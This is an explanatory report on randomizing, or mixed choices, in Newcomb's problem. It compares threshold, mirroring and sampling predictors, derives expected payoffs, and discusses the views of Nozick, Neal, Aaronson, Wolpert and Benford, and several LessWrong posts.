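# Randomizing against a Newcomb predictor

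## What is Newcomb's problem, and what does it mean to randomize in it?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A player may take one box or two, and a predictor has already decided what to put in one of them, based on a prediction of the player's choice. The physicist William Newcomb, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. It reached a wider public through Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* in 1973 and 1974. Most of the debate since then has been about whether the player should take one box or both, but the player could also decide by tossing a coin.

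### The boxes and the order of events

One box is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. K stands for the thousand and M for the million.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) describes how the procedure might run in practice. The player first spends a short while in an examination room, where the predictor may take measurements and consult her history. After she leaves, the predictor makes its prediction. It puts M in the opaque box if it expects her to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects her to take both. Nobody can change the contents after that. The player then goes into a second room, where she has paper, pencil and as much time as she wants, and takes either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). She keeps whatever money she finds.

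| | Predictor expected one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

To keep the problem simple, we assume that the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The player plays once, cares only about the money, and values each additional dollar as much as the last. She knows the rules and how often the predictor is right, but not what it predicted about her.

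Nozick imagined a predictor that was almost certain to be right. Later writers often use 90% accuracy instead, as this report does. This means that the predictor is right about 90% of the players who take one box and 90% of those who take both. A 90% success rate across all players would not be enough, because if nine in ten players take both boxes, a predictor could reach that rate by always predicting two-boxing, without knowing anything about individual players.

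### The case for one box and the case for two

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that a person should choose the act that she would expect to turn out best if she learned she was going to do it. If the player learned that she was about to take one box, she could be 90% confident that the million was there, so her expected winnings would be 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. If she learned that she was about to take both, she could be only 10% confident that the million was there, because the predictor would probably have foreseen her choice. Her expected winnings would then be 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box.

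Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. By the time the player chooses, the million is either in the opaque box or not, and her choice cannot change that. If it is there, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only the opaque one. If it is not, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one, so two-boxing brings $1,000 more in either case. If q is her probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing has an expected value of qM and two-boxing has an expected value of qM + K. The difference is K for any q, so the predictor's 90% accuracy does not affect the comparison.

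Both theories average the same four payoffs and differ only in the weights. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, gives short definitions, which in slightly altered notation are

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × D(A, S) for EDT, and

U(A) = Σ P(S) × D(A, S) for CDT.

Here A is an act, S ranges over the states that the player cannot influence (box full, box empty), and D(A, S) is how much she wants the result of doing A in state S. V uses the probability of each state conditional on the act, while U uses the unconditional probability because the act does nothing to bring the state about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts auspicious acts, which are signs of something good, with efficacious acts, which produce it. Usually the same act is both, but in Newcomb's problem one-boxing is auspicious and two-boxing is efficacious.

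CDT favours two-boxing however accurate the predictor is, while EDT favours one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy R is high enough that R × M is greater than K + (1 − R) × M, or R > 1/2 + K/(2M). With the usual prizes this threshold is 50.05%, so the two theories disagree even about a predictor that does very slightly better than guesswork. Nozick, as guest columnist in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), reported that many of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* had worked out the same number. The threshold depends on the ratio of the prizes, and would rise to 55% if M were only ten times K.

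Nozick leaned towards taking two boxes, and in the column he supported this with a story about inheritance. A man does not know whether S or T was his father. S died young of a hereditary disease, and the gene responsible also produces a scholarly temperament. T did not have the gene. The man would rather go to graduate school than play professional baseball, but he reasons that an academic career would be a sign of the gene, so he chooses baseball to live longer. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since nothing the man does now can change who his father was. A two-boxer thinks that giving up the thousand is the same mistake. Gallow makes a related point with a smaller set of prizes, in a game played on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, who can see into the boxes but may not say what they contain. Whatever he sees, he will beg for the choice that adds a little more money, and a follower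 of EDT will refuse him.

One-boxers reply that they tend to leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Defenders of CDT accept this, but answer that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, and that being offered less doesn't mean someone chose badly. The dispute remains unsettled. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner with a solution, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while most of the rest thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

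### Leaving the choice to chance

In ordinary games, a standard defence against an opponent who is good at predicting your moves is to randomize. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move with probability one third leaves the opponent no pattern to exploit. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and a Newcomb player can do something similar. She makes a *mixed choice* when she chooses a probability for each act and lets a chance device pick the act. Her *odds*, p, are the probability she gives to one-boxing (a number between 0 and 1, not a bookmaker's ratio), and the *draw* is the act the device picks on a given occasion.

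Suppose she decides to roll a ten-sided die and take one box on 1 to 8 and both boxes on 9 or 10. Her odds of one-boxing are p = 0.8. If she rolls a 9, the draw is two-boxing. The ordinary choices are the extreme cases, p = 1 for one-boxing and p = 0 for two-boxing. A mixed choice also requires her to act on the result, because taking both boxes whatever the die shows is just two-boxing.

The odds and the draw need separate names because a predictor may know one without the other. A thorough examination of the player might reveal that she plans to roll a ten-sided die and which numbers she has assigned to each act, but not that she will roll a 9. If she rolls the night before and remembers the result, the predictor may be able to detect it as it would any other intention. To keep the draw hidden from the predictor, she has to roll after it has filled the opaque box or left it empty.

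Randomizing has bothered people who think about the problem because the set-up assumes that someone can predict the player, and a coin seems to let her avoid being predicted. If every player tossed a fair coin whose result the predictor could not foresee, it would predict half of them correctly in the long run, however well it understood their characters. That is just under the 50.05% accuracy required for EDT to favour taking one box.

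Nozick addressed this worry in the 1969 paper that first put the problem in print. Its first endnote stipulates that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects the player to randomize, and the 1974 column contains the same rule in a parenthesis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his blog post *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, also warns readers that flipping a coin will not get them out of the problem. When one of Gardner's correspondents proposed to win by scanning the boxes first, a move that the predictor had supposedly not anticipated, Nozick asked what was to stop the predictor from taking it into account. The same question applies to a player who uses a coin, because the predictor may foresee that the player will use it even if it cannot foresee how the coin will land.

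Neal doubts that randomizing matters much in the standard problem. A player convinced by either argument already prefers one act and has no reason to flip a coin, and a player who finds the two acts equally good can just pick one. But Neal thinks the player may do best to choose at random if the predictor works by running several somewhat unreliable simulations of her thinking.

### Four things people call randomizing

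Discussions of the coin often go wrong because participants have different devices in mind. In each case below, the player does not know at the start which act she will end up doing, but the cases differ in how much the predictor can know.

The simplest case is an *unpredictable coin*, a chance device whose result the predictor cannot foresee, though it may foresee that the player will use the device and with what odds. At least on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, no physically possible predictor could foresee whether a Geiger counter will click in the next second, so the counter would qualify. An ordinary coin also qualifies if the predictor has no way to calculate how it will land. Whether a coin is unpredictable therefore depends on the predictor, and the player can have an unpredictable coin even in a deterministic world.

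The same ordinary coin may not protect the player against a more powerful predictor. Neal considers predictors that simulate the player's thoughts in detail. Since her thoughts respond to what she sees and hears, the simulation has to include her surroundings, and perhaps the coins she flips. When commenters on the blog post raised the influence of the environment, Aaronson likewise postulated a predictor that can simulate the environment along with the player. The toss still looks random to her, but the predictor knows the result before she does and can fill the box to match. In a story by the philosopher John Leslie (1991) that fits this pattern, the narrator has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and "often as randomly as I could", and has always found a note in the opaque box that correctly named the choice. The notes are signed "Professor Laplace", after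 the mathematician who imagined an intellect able to calculate the whole future from the present state of the world.

A computer program that needs a random number usually calculates one by applying a fixed rule over and over to a starting number, called the seed. For example, a program might start with 7 and repeatedly multiply by 5, add 3 and take the remainder after division by 16. The results begin 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5. A player who takes one box whenever the number is 8 or more, and two otherwise, would take two, two, one, one, one and two boxes. This looks haphazard, but anyone who has the rule and the seed can produce the same list in advance. Practical generators use far more complicated rules, and without the seed their output can be very hard to tell from real coin tosses. The player is then protected as long as she keeps the seed from the predictor. If she takes the seed from a Geiger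 counter after the predictor has filled the box, she again has the equivalent of an unpredictable coin.

The last case needs no equipment. Neal's example is a player who decides to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. Hardly anyone knows offhand whether they do, so the outcome is effectively random to her until she does the sum. In Aaronson's post, the player's mind wanders to a disliked counsellor at summer camp, and she counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar". The total is 27, which is odd, so she opens one box. Trying to think of something random is a weaker version of the same method, because people making up random numbers fall into habits, such as running through all the available numbers too quickly before repeating one.

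How well a mental trick works depends on how the predictor makes its predictions. Aaronson thinks the player could tie her choice to any memory or passing feeling, so a predictor that could reliably foresee the choice could also foresee everything else about her. That applies to a predictor that is almost never wrong about anyone. A less capable predictor might rely on statistics, such as how often philosophy graduate students have taken both boxes, which contain no information about the digits of one student's phone number. Against that predictor, choosing by the sum of those digits works as well as flipping a coin. It fails against a predictor that can simulate her doing the addition, or that has her phone number and has heard her describe the plan.

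## What can a predictor predict about a player who randomizes?

When a player tosses a coin to decide, a predictor can base its prediction on the outcome of her toss, the odds, or a simulation of her decision. In the simulation, the predictor makes its own toss in place of hers and uses the result as its prediction.

The LessWrong post *How to formalize predictors* compares these options using a player, Bob, who tosses a fair coin to choose between one-boxing and two-boxing. A predictor of the act learns which he will choose. A predictor of the odds learns only that the two choices are equally likely. A sampling predictor gets a definite answer, such as one-boxing, but the answer matches Bob's choice only half the time because the predictor's toss is separate from his.

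### The act, the odds or a sample

One commenter on the post worked out what predictors with different powers would know. A predictor that can only read Bob's thoughts knows the odds before the toss and the result after it. One that can also calculate how the coin will land knows in advance what Bob will do. If the coin is a quantum device, the commenter said this second predictor could get only a sample, though presumably it would know the odds too.

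When people merely try to act randomly, even a crude predictor can guess most people's choices better than chance, whereas with an unpredictable coin it can predict only the odds. Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 18* describes a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next. It was right 70% to 80% of the time, partly because people alternate too often, and Aaronson could not beat it even knowing how it worked. Against one student, who said he "just used his free will", it was right exactly 50% of the time.

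*How to formalize predictors* favors sampling over the alternatives. The paper argues that predicting the act demands too much of the predictor, which would have to foresee every source of randomness the player might use as well as her thinking. Its objection to predicting the odds is that a predictor that knows p, her probability of one-boxing, exactly can follow rules that leave her with no best choice. Suppose it fills the box unless she is certain to take both. Any p above zero then secures the million, and she also gets the thousand whenever the draw is two-boxing, so a smaller p is always better until p reaches zero and she loses the million. Since she can always choose a smaller p that is still above zero, no choice is best.

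A predictor that only samples cannot follow this rule. It can come closest by running the player's decision many times and filling the box if any run ends in one-boxing. With 100 runs, a player who one-boxes with probability 0.001 would find the million only about 9.5% of the time, because most sets of 100 runs would contain no one-boxing. Very small probabilities are now a bad idea, and the player's best choice is about p = 0.11. In a comment, the post's author adds that repeated sampling gives the predictor nearly the same knowledge as the probability itself would, without the infinite precision that causes the trouble.

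With sampling, the post can also treat Newcomb's problem as a one-player game with no predictor. The player faces the same decision twice and cannot tell the two occasions apart. Her choice on one occasion determines what goes into the opaque box, and her choice on the other determines what she takes. Variants can be treated the same way. If both boxes are transparent, for example, the predictor samples what she would do on seeing them both full.

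Another commenter was not convinced, arguing that a rational agent may still have to face a game that is cumbersome to write down, and that a decision theory can rank the available odds correctly even if none of them is best. The commenter was more sympathetic to the point about hard work, because in practice it is easy to build agents that no realistic predictor could foresee, but still wanted a theory that did not depend on agents' ability to avoid prediction. The author replied that sampling leads to games that always have a solution, and that this was partly a matter of taste.

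That seems a fair description of the argument. It gives a mathematician a reason to work with samples, but it does not show that a predictor could never know the odds. For example, a predictor that has read the player's written plan for her die knows p without running anything. A third commenter suggested keeping all the options and stating which one each problem uses.

### The filling rule and the expected payoff

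The player's expected winnings depend less on how the predictor works than on how often it fills the opaque box for players like her. The *filling rule* f(p) is the probability that the predictor fills the box for a player who one-boxes with probability p.

A *threshold predictor* learns the odds and predicts the more likely act, so f(p) is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when it is below. (At exactly one half, the problem needs a rule for ties.) A *mirroring predictor* also learns the odds, but fills the box with the same probability p. A predictor that takes a single sample has the same filling rule, because the sample is one-boxing with probability p. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. The probability that two particular simulations one-box and the other does not is p²(1 − p). There are three such pairs, and all three simulations one-box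 with probability p³, so f(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

We can calculate the payoff from the filling rule if we assume that the draw and the filling are independent given the player's odds. Someone who knew her odds would learn nothing more about the box from seeing the result of her draw. This assumption holds if she has an unpredictable coin and the predictor fills the box before she tosses it. Given her odds, the probability of each of the four possible outcomes is then the probability of the draw's result times the probability of the box's contents.

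| Outcome | Probability | Player wins |
|---|---|---|
| Box full, player takes one | f(p) × p | M |
| Box full, player takes both | f(p) × (1 − p) | M + K |
| Box empty, player takes one | (1 − f(p)) × p | 0 |
| Box empty, player takes both | (1 − f(p)) × (1 − p) | K |

The million appears in the two rows where the box is full, whose probabilities add up to f(p). The thousand appears in the two rows where she takes both boxes, whose probabilities add up to 1 − p. Her expected payoff is therefore

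u(p) = M f(p) + K(1 − p).

Aaronson works through the same four cases for a mirroring predictor, where f(p) = p. A player who one-boxes with probability 0.8 can expect $200 from the transparent box whatever the predictor does, and the expected amount from the opaque box depends on f(0.8).

The average would be the same without the independence assumption. She always takes the opaque box, so it adds M whenever it is full, and the transparent box adds K whenever she takes both. A predictor that foresees the draw perfectly fills the opaque box exactly when she is going to one-box, which happens with probability p. A mirroring predictor fills it with the same probability, so her average payoff is the same against either. But she can leave with $1,001,000 or with nothing only if she faces the mirroring predictor.

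The two also differ in accuracy. When the draw and the filling are independent, the predictor is right with probability p × f(p) + (1 − p) × (1 − f(p)). For p = 0.8, this gives the following results.

| Predictor | Probability that it fills the box | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Foresees the draw | 0.8 | 100% |
| Threshold predictor | 1 | 80% |
| Majority of three samples | 0.896 | 73.8% |
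| Mirroring predictor, or one sample | 0.8 | 68% |

The mirroring predictor is right only half the time against a fair coin, as Neal notes. A commenter on Aaronson's blog post similarly objected that a coin would defeat the predictor because nobody can predict the flip with certainty. Aaronson replied that the predictor only has to calculate the probabilities of the player's choices to make her expected payoff depend on them. This answers the claim that a coin gets the player out of the problem. But in Aaronson's version the predictor has never been wrong, and a mirroring predictor would soon make mistakes against players who use coins.

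### Can a reliable predictor face an unpredictable coin?

Some people conclude that a reliable predictor and a player who randomizes unpredictably cannot both be in the same problem. If the player takes one box with probability p and the predictor cannot foresee the draw, its chance of being right is an average of p and 1 − p, weighted by how often it predicts each act. That chance cannot be higher than the larger of the two, and for a fair coin it is 50%. So if a predictor is guaranteed to be right about every player at least 90% of the time, no player can randomize unpredictably with p between 0.1 and 0.9.

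Readers raised this objection to *Cheating Omega*, a LessWrong post whose narrator plans to toss two quantum coins and take both boxes only if both land tails. One-boxing then has a probability of 75%, so the narrator expects the predictor, Omega, to predict it. Several commenters answered that Omega's predictions would be less accurate than the problem stipulates, or that the post had changed the problem. One pointed out that the plan assumes the player has information hidden from Omega, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Omega knows nearly everything.

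The author replied that a perfect predictor is only a limiting case, while quantum random number generators are real, so a decision theory should be able to handle them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) similarly holds that artificial agents can almost always randomize independently in practice. If so, the predictor's accuracy cannot be guaranteed. *Cheating Omega* itself acknowledges that once players start using dice, Omega's record will get worse, and later players will not know whether Omega or the dice caused the errors.

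A predictor can still have a good record when some players toss coins, provided the record is an average over many players and not a guarantee about each one. Suppose four fifths of players decide firmly, half to take one box and half to take both, and the predictor predicts them all correctly. The remaining fifth toss fair coins, and the predictor guesses. It will be right about 90% of the players who take one box and 90% of those who take both, as the usual version of the problem requires. But a player who is about to toss a coin knows she is in the remaining fifth, for whom the predictor is right only 50% of the time.

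Neal has a condition meant to exclude this kind of private knowledge, labelled (k) in a list of requirements for a proper Newcomb problem. Write C for the event that the prediction is correct, B for everything the player knows while she deliberates, and R for the predictor's accuracy. Condition (k) is

P(C | takes one box, B) = P(C | takes both boxes, B) = R.

So nothing she knows about herself, including how her deliberations are going, should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given either act. EDT needs this condition. When an EDT follower calculates that one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000, she applies the predictor's general success rate to her own case, which would be a mistake if she knew that she was unusually hard to predict. Neal remarks that (k) is easier to believe of a very accurate predictor. A player might suspect that she is among the 10% a predictor gets wrong,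 but it is harder to believe that she is among the 0.01% a better one gets wrong. A player with a coin, however, has a definite reason to think she is unusually hard to predict.

Neal's own example has no firm deciders. Half the players take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly and predicts the more likely act for each. With a thousand players, the typical result would be as follows.

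| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 players with odds 0.8 (box full) | 400 | 100 |
| 500 players with odds 0.2 (box empty) | 100 | 400 |

Of the 500 players who take one box, 400 find it full, and of the 500 who take both, 400 find the opaque box empty. An observer who saw only the players' choices and what the boxes contained would conclude that the predictor was right 80% of the time about each kind of player.

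A player who has settled on a 0.8 chance of one-boxing knows more than the observer. She can work out that the predictor must have put her in the group it expects to one-box, so the million is there. For her, the probability that the prediction is right is therefore 1 if her die comes up for one box and 0 if it comes up for both, whereas condition (k) requires it to be 0.8 in each case.

This also removes the disagreement between EDT and CDT, at least for the moment. She is sure that the box is full, so she expects an extra $1,000 if she takes both boxes, and EDT now agrees with CDT that she should. But she cannot exploit this by habitually ignoring the die. If she always ended up taking both boxes, her odds would never have been 0.8, and she would have had no reason to think the box was full.

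Neal's remedy is a weaker condition, (k′), which drops the reference to the act:

P(C | B) = R.

The player with odds of 0.8 satisfies this condition. Before she rolls, she knows what the predictor predicted but not whether her choice will match it. She gives the prediction a 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 chance of being right. The same kind of calculation gives 0.8 for a player with odds of 0.2.

Condition (k′) allows players to use an unpredictable coin, but only in some ways. If R is 0.8, no player can have a chance of one-boxing between 0.2 and 0.8, because the predictor could not be right about her often enough. A good predictor would be right too often about players who have firmly decided, but Neal allows it to randomize, so it could deliberately get some of them wrong. To be right exactly 80% of the time about everyone, it would have to fill the box for only 80% of players who are certain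 to one-box, but for 87.5% of those with a 0.9 chance of one-boxing and 100% of those with a 0.8 chance. A firm one-boxer would thus find the box empty more often than a player who randomized with either of those chances, which goes against the spirit of the problem.

Neal also mentions, without pursuing it, a different way to count the predictor's successes. If an observer can find out the odds a player is using, a prediction of one-boxing could count as correct whenever p is at least one half, whatever she ends up doing. A threshold predictor would then never be wrong, even about someone who had a 0.51 probability of one-boxing but took both boxes. Its perfect record would, however, measure how well it predicts players' odds rather than their choices. When players may use unpredictable coins, stating the filling rule and deriving the accuracy from it is less confusing than stipulating an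 accuracy and then asking whether the players' odds allow it.

### Are there two games?

Wolpert and Benford, in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2010), think that the conflict is more fundamental, and that the problem as usually told mixes up two games with different rules. They let the player choose a probability for each act, so their analysis includes mixed choices. They write the joint probability of the player's act, y, and the prediction, g, in different ways for two imaginary players, whom they call Fearful and Realist.

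Fearful thinks the predictor's skill fixes P(g | y), the probability of each prediction given each act, and the player controls only P(y), so the joint distribution is P(g | y) × P(y). If the predictor is accurate enough, Fearful does best to one-box with probability 1. Realist thinks the predictor fixes P(g) and the player can choose any P(y) regardless of the prediction, so the joint distribution is P(y) × P(g), and the best choice is to take both boxes with probability 1. On this view, each player correctly answers a different question, and the paradox comes from not specifying which question is being asked. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) similarly traces one-boxing and two-boxing to different definitions of a free choice.

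Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once, except in a trivial way. Let α > 1/2 be the predictor's accuracy for each act, and let p again be the probability of one-boxing.

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to one-box | αp | (1 − α)(1 − p) |
| Predicted to two-box | (1 − α)p | α(1 − p) |

If the act is independent of the prediction, the ratio of one-boxing to two-boxing must be the same in each row, so

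αp / [(1 − α)(1 − p)] = (1 − α)p / [α(1 − p)].

The p's cancel and leave α² = (1 − α)², which is true only if α is one half. The only exception is when p is 0 or 1, which leaves one of the columns empty. So if a player's act is independent of the prediction, the predictor can have better than even accuracy for each act only if she doesn't randomize. With α = 0.9 and a fair coin, for example, the coin would have to be predictable, landing on one-boxing nine times in ten when the predictor had filled the box and one time in ten when it had not.

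The proof works for any accuracy above one half, which is why Wolpert and Benford call the stipulation of a perfect predictor "a red herring". They also observe that the proof doesn't depend on when the prediction is made, so the "prediction" could come after the choice. Fearful would then worry that the predictor can see what she chose, while Realist would believe that she can hide her choice completely. In practice, Realist can hide it by choosing with an unpredictable coin tossed after the box is filled.

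Neal objects that Realist's game isn't Newcomb's problem. The predictor's skill defines the problem, and a predictor has no skill if its prediction is independent of the act. A two-boxer also doesn't have to believe in Realist's game. A follower of CDT can accept that one-boxers usually find the million, and denies only that taking one box puts it there.

Wolpert and Benford's diagnosis of why philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem therefore looks wrong, since CDT and EDT disagree even when everyone accepts that the predictor has skill. Their algebra is more useful for a player who randomizes, and Neal's example shows why. Across all thousand players, the acts and predictions follow Fearful's distribution, with an accuracy of 0.8 for each act. Among the 500 players with odds of 0.8, they follow Realist's, because the predictor has filled every box, whatever the die then shows. The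 predictor's skill lies entirely in sorting players by their odds, so once a player knows her own odds, the draw gives her no further information about the box.

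## How much can a player gain by randomizing?

A player who is certain to take one box gives up the $1,000 in the transparent box. If she randomizes, she sometimes collects it, but she may also lower her chance of finding the million. Compared with firm one-boxing, her expected gain is

g(p) = K(1 − p) − M[f(1) − f(p)].

She can expect K(1 − p) from the transparent box, which is at most $1,000. She loses M[f(1) − f(p)] if the predictor fills the opaque box less often for her than for a firm one-boxer. With the usual prizes, a drop of a tenth of a percentage point in her chance of a full box cancels the full $1,000, so whether she gains by randomizing depends almost entirely on the filling rule.

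The best odds here are the ones a player would choose if she could commit to them before the predictor examined her. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls this the *ex ante* optimal policy. A CDT follower who is already looking at the boxes would not normally rank the odds this way. She regards the contents as fixed, so her odds can affect only K(1 − p), which is largest when p = 0. The figures below assume that the player will act on the result of the coin toss.

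### Betting on the likelier act

The narrator of *Cheating Omega*, who will take both boxes only if two coins both land tails, treats Omega as a threshold predictor. The post compares Omega's position to guessing the colors of sweets drawn from a large urn with three purple sweets for every yellow one. Guessing purple every time is right most often, so Omega likewise predicts one-boxing and fills the box. The narrator wins $1,000,000 in three of the four equally likely outcomes and $1,001,000 in the fourth, for an average of $1,000,250.

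Other odds do slightly better. The average is $1,000,490 with p = 0.51 and $1,000,499.99 with p = 0.50001. It approaches $1,000,500 as p falls towards one half, but whether any player can reach that figure depends on how the predictor treats ties. If it fills the box in a tie, a fair coin is worth exactly $1,000,500 and p = 1/2 is the best choice. If it leaves the box empty, a fair coin is worth only $500, and if it tosses its own coin to settle ties, a fair coin is worth $500,500. In the last two cases, the player can improve on any p above one half by moving closer to one half, so there are no best odds.

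In practice, it would be foolish to set p very close to 0.5. Lowering p from 0.75 to 0.51 adds $240 to the player's expected winnings, but she loses $1 million if the predictor mistakenly judges her more likely to two-box than to one-box. The change is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of that mistake by less than 0.024 percentage points, or about one in 4,200.

Errors unrelated to the player's odds are less of a problem. *Cheating Omega* considers a predictor that rolls a quantum die and reverses its usual prediction one time in a hundred. A firm one-boxer averages $990,000, the player with two coins $990,250, and a firm two-boxer $11,000. The die lowers the chance of a full box equally for everyone whose odds are above one half, so the two coins are still worth $250. They add the same amount when Omega reverses 49.9% of its predictions, where the three players average $501,000, $501,250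 and $500,000, respectively.

The post then supposes that Omega predicts by tossing a coin. It miscalculates the value of two-boxing as $500,500, the same as the limit for a player with quantum dice, and concludes that for such a player "Newcomb's problem is not Newcomblike". A two-boxer facing this predictor gets $1,001,000 half the time and $1,000 the other half, an average of $501,000. The difference arises because a player who randomizes at nearly even odds gets the extra $1,000 only about half the time, while a two-boxer always gets it. Two-boxing beats randomizing this way only when the predictor's accuracy is below 50.025%. Above that level, a player who randomizes has the same reason as a firm one-boxer to want the predictor to expect one-boxing, so the problem is as Newcomblike as it was before.

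A threshold predictor thus lets the player gain at most K/2. At the usual stakes that is only 0.05% of the million, because the million is a thousand times K. The possible gain is much larger when the prizes are closer together. With K = $100,000 the limit is $50,000, and with K = $900,000 it is $450,000. In the second case, a player who randomized could expect nearly $1,450,000, while a firm one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and a firm two-boxer gets $900,000.

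### Moving the threshold

The predictor need not set its threshold at one half. If it fills the box only when p is above some level t, the player's gain approaches K(1 − t). A commenter on *Cheating Omega* proposed leaving the box empty unless the player was certain to take one box, which comes close to Nozick's punishing clause. Another objected that nobody could then win the million, since there is always some chance of dying before deciding. The proposed threshold then became 99.95%, which allows for accidents and leaves the player a gain of at most fifty cents.

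The most lenient threshold, t = 0, gives the rule from *How to formalize predictors*, under which the predictor fills the box unless two-boxing is certain. This leaves the player with no best odds, because she can always expect more by lowering p, as long as it stays above zero. She expects $1,000,990 with p = 0.01 and $1,000,999 with p = 0.001, and her expected payoff approaches $1,001,000 as p approaches zero.

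The trouble comes from the jump in f(p), not from the generosity of the rule. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), point out that a best policy always exists when the environment responds continuously to the agent's probabilities. With two acts, if f(p) has no jumps, the graph of u(p) is an unbroken curve from p = 0 to p = 1, so it has a highest point. If f(p) jumps, u(p) may approach a maximum that it never reaches. Bell and colleagues expect continuity to be common in practice. Extracting exact probabilities from a program's source code may be infeasible, but a predictor with the code can always estimate them by running the program repeatedly. For a fixed number of runs, the probability of each result changes smoothly with p.

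This costs the player little under the sampling version of the lenient rule with 100 runs. Here f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, and u(p) is highest where 100M(1 − p)⁹⁹ = K, at the odds of about 0.11 found in the last section. On average, she gets $890 from the transparent box and loses about $9 to the small chance that all 100 runs end in two-boxing. Her gain is $881, compared with a limit of $1,000 when the predictor knows her odds exactly.

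In all these cases, a firm one-boxer is at least as likely as anyone else to find the million, so randomizing gains at most K. The gain can be much larger if firm one-boxers find the million less often than players who randomize. For example, the predictor in the last section had to be right exactly 80% of the time about every player. Against it, a firm one-boxer would average $800,000 and a player with p = 0.8 would average $1,000,200. Nearly all of that $200,200 gain comes from the odd requirement of equal accuracy.

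### Matching the player's odds

The mirroring predictor, which Aaronson proposed in the 2005 blog post as an answer to the coin, does not bet on the likelier act at all. With f(p) = p,

u(p) = Mp + K(1 − p) = K + (M − K)p.

The average payoff rises in a straight line from $1,000 at p = 0 to $1,000,000 at p = 1. Each percentage point of two-boxing adds $10 from the transparent box and takes away $10,000 from the opaque one, a net loss of $9,990. The narrator of *Cheating Omega* earned an extra $250 by using two coins, but here the same method lowers the average to $750,250.

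When a student asked about the coin during Aaronson's lecture on free will, Aaronson gave the same calculation and concluded that randomness "doesn't change the fundamental nature of the paradox at all". Neal agrees that the mirroring rule preserves the conflict, because EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0.

A reader of *Cheating Omega* also suggested the mirroring rule, and a reply said the best choice under it was p = 1/2, for an expected $250,000. The formula gives $500,500 at p = 1/2 and nearly twice that at p = 1. The reply seems to have counted only the outcome in which the player gets both prizes. The probability of that outcome, p(1 − p), is highest at p = 1/2, but the expected payoff also depends on the other outcomes.

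With a mirroring predictor the best odds are always at one end of the line. This remains true if the predictor makes mistakes. To test learning algorithms, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use the rule

f(p) = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α),

where α is the predictor's accuracy about a player who has firmly decided. The payoff is still a straight line in p, with slope M(2α − 1) − K. It rises if α is greater than 1/2 + K/(2M), which is 0.55 at the stakes Aryal and colleagues use and 50.05% at the usual ones. Above that accuracy, firm one-boxing is best. Below it, firm two-boxing is best. No accuracy makes a coin better than both.

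Randomizing doesn't help when the prizes are closer together either. Bell and colleagues use a mirroring rule with M = 10 and K = 5, and the best policy is still to one-box every time. As long as M is larger than K, moving any probability to two-boxing lowers the player's expected winnings.

The last section showed that a predictor that foresees the draw produces the same average winnings as a mirroring predictor, but the spread of winnings is different. These are the possibilities for the player with two coins.

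| Predictor | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 75% | 25% | $1,000,250 |
| Foresees the draw | 0 | 25% | 75% | 0 | $750,250 |
| Mirroring | 18.75% | 6.25% | 56.25% | 18.75% | $750,250 |

Commenters on *Cheating Omega* found other ways to reach $750,250. One proposed that Omega entangle the box's contents with the quantum coins, so that the million would appear if at least one coin landed heads. The post's author objected that this lets the contents change after the choice, which would turn the problem into an ordinary exchange. Another commenter proposed that Omega calculate the player's chance of two-boxing and remove that share of the million in advance. The narrator would then find $750,000 in the opaque box every time and leave with either that or $751,000.

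The post ends with the same result. Omega admits that it predicted by tossing a quantum coin and that it destroys the universe whenever the prediction is wrong. After the narrator crosses out the outcomes that nobody survives, three wins of $1,000,000 and one of $1,000 remain, as if Omega had foreseen how the coins would land.

A player who values each additional dollar equally has no reason to care about these differences. They could matter to anyone else, especially when K is close to M. With K = $900,000 and a fair coin, a predictor that foresees the draw leaves the player with $900,000 or $1,000,000, while a mirroring predictor may leave her with nothing or with $1,900,000. The average payoff is $950,000 in both cases, $50,000 less than she could have had for certain.

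Against the two coins, a threshold predictor is right 75% of the time and a mirroring predictor only 62.5%. A predictor that aimed only for accuracy would therefore not mirror the player's odds, and against such a predictor the narrator of *Cheating Omega* is right about the $250. Mirroring is more natural for a predictor that runs one simulation of the player and copies the result, without ever learning her odds.

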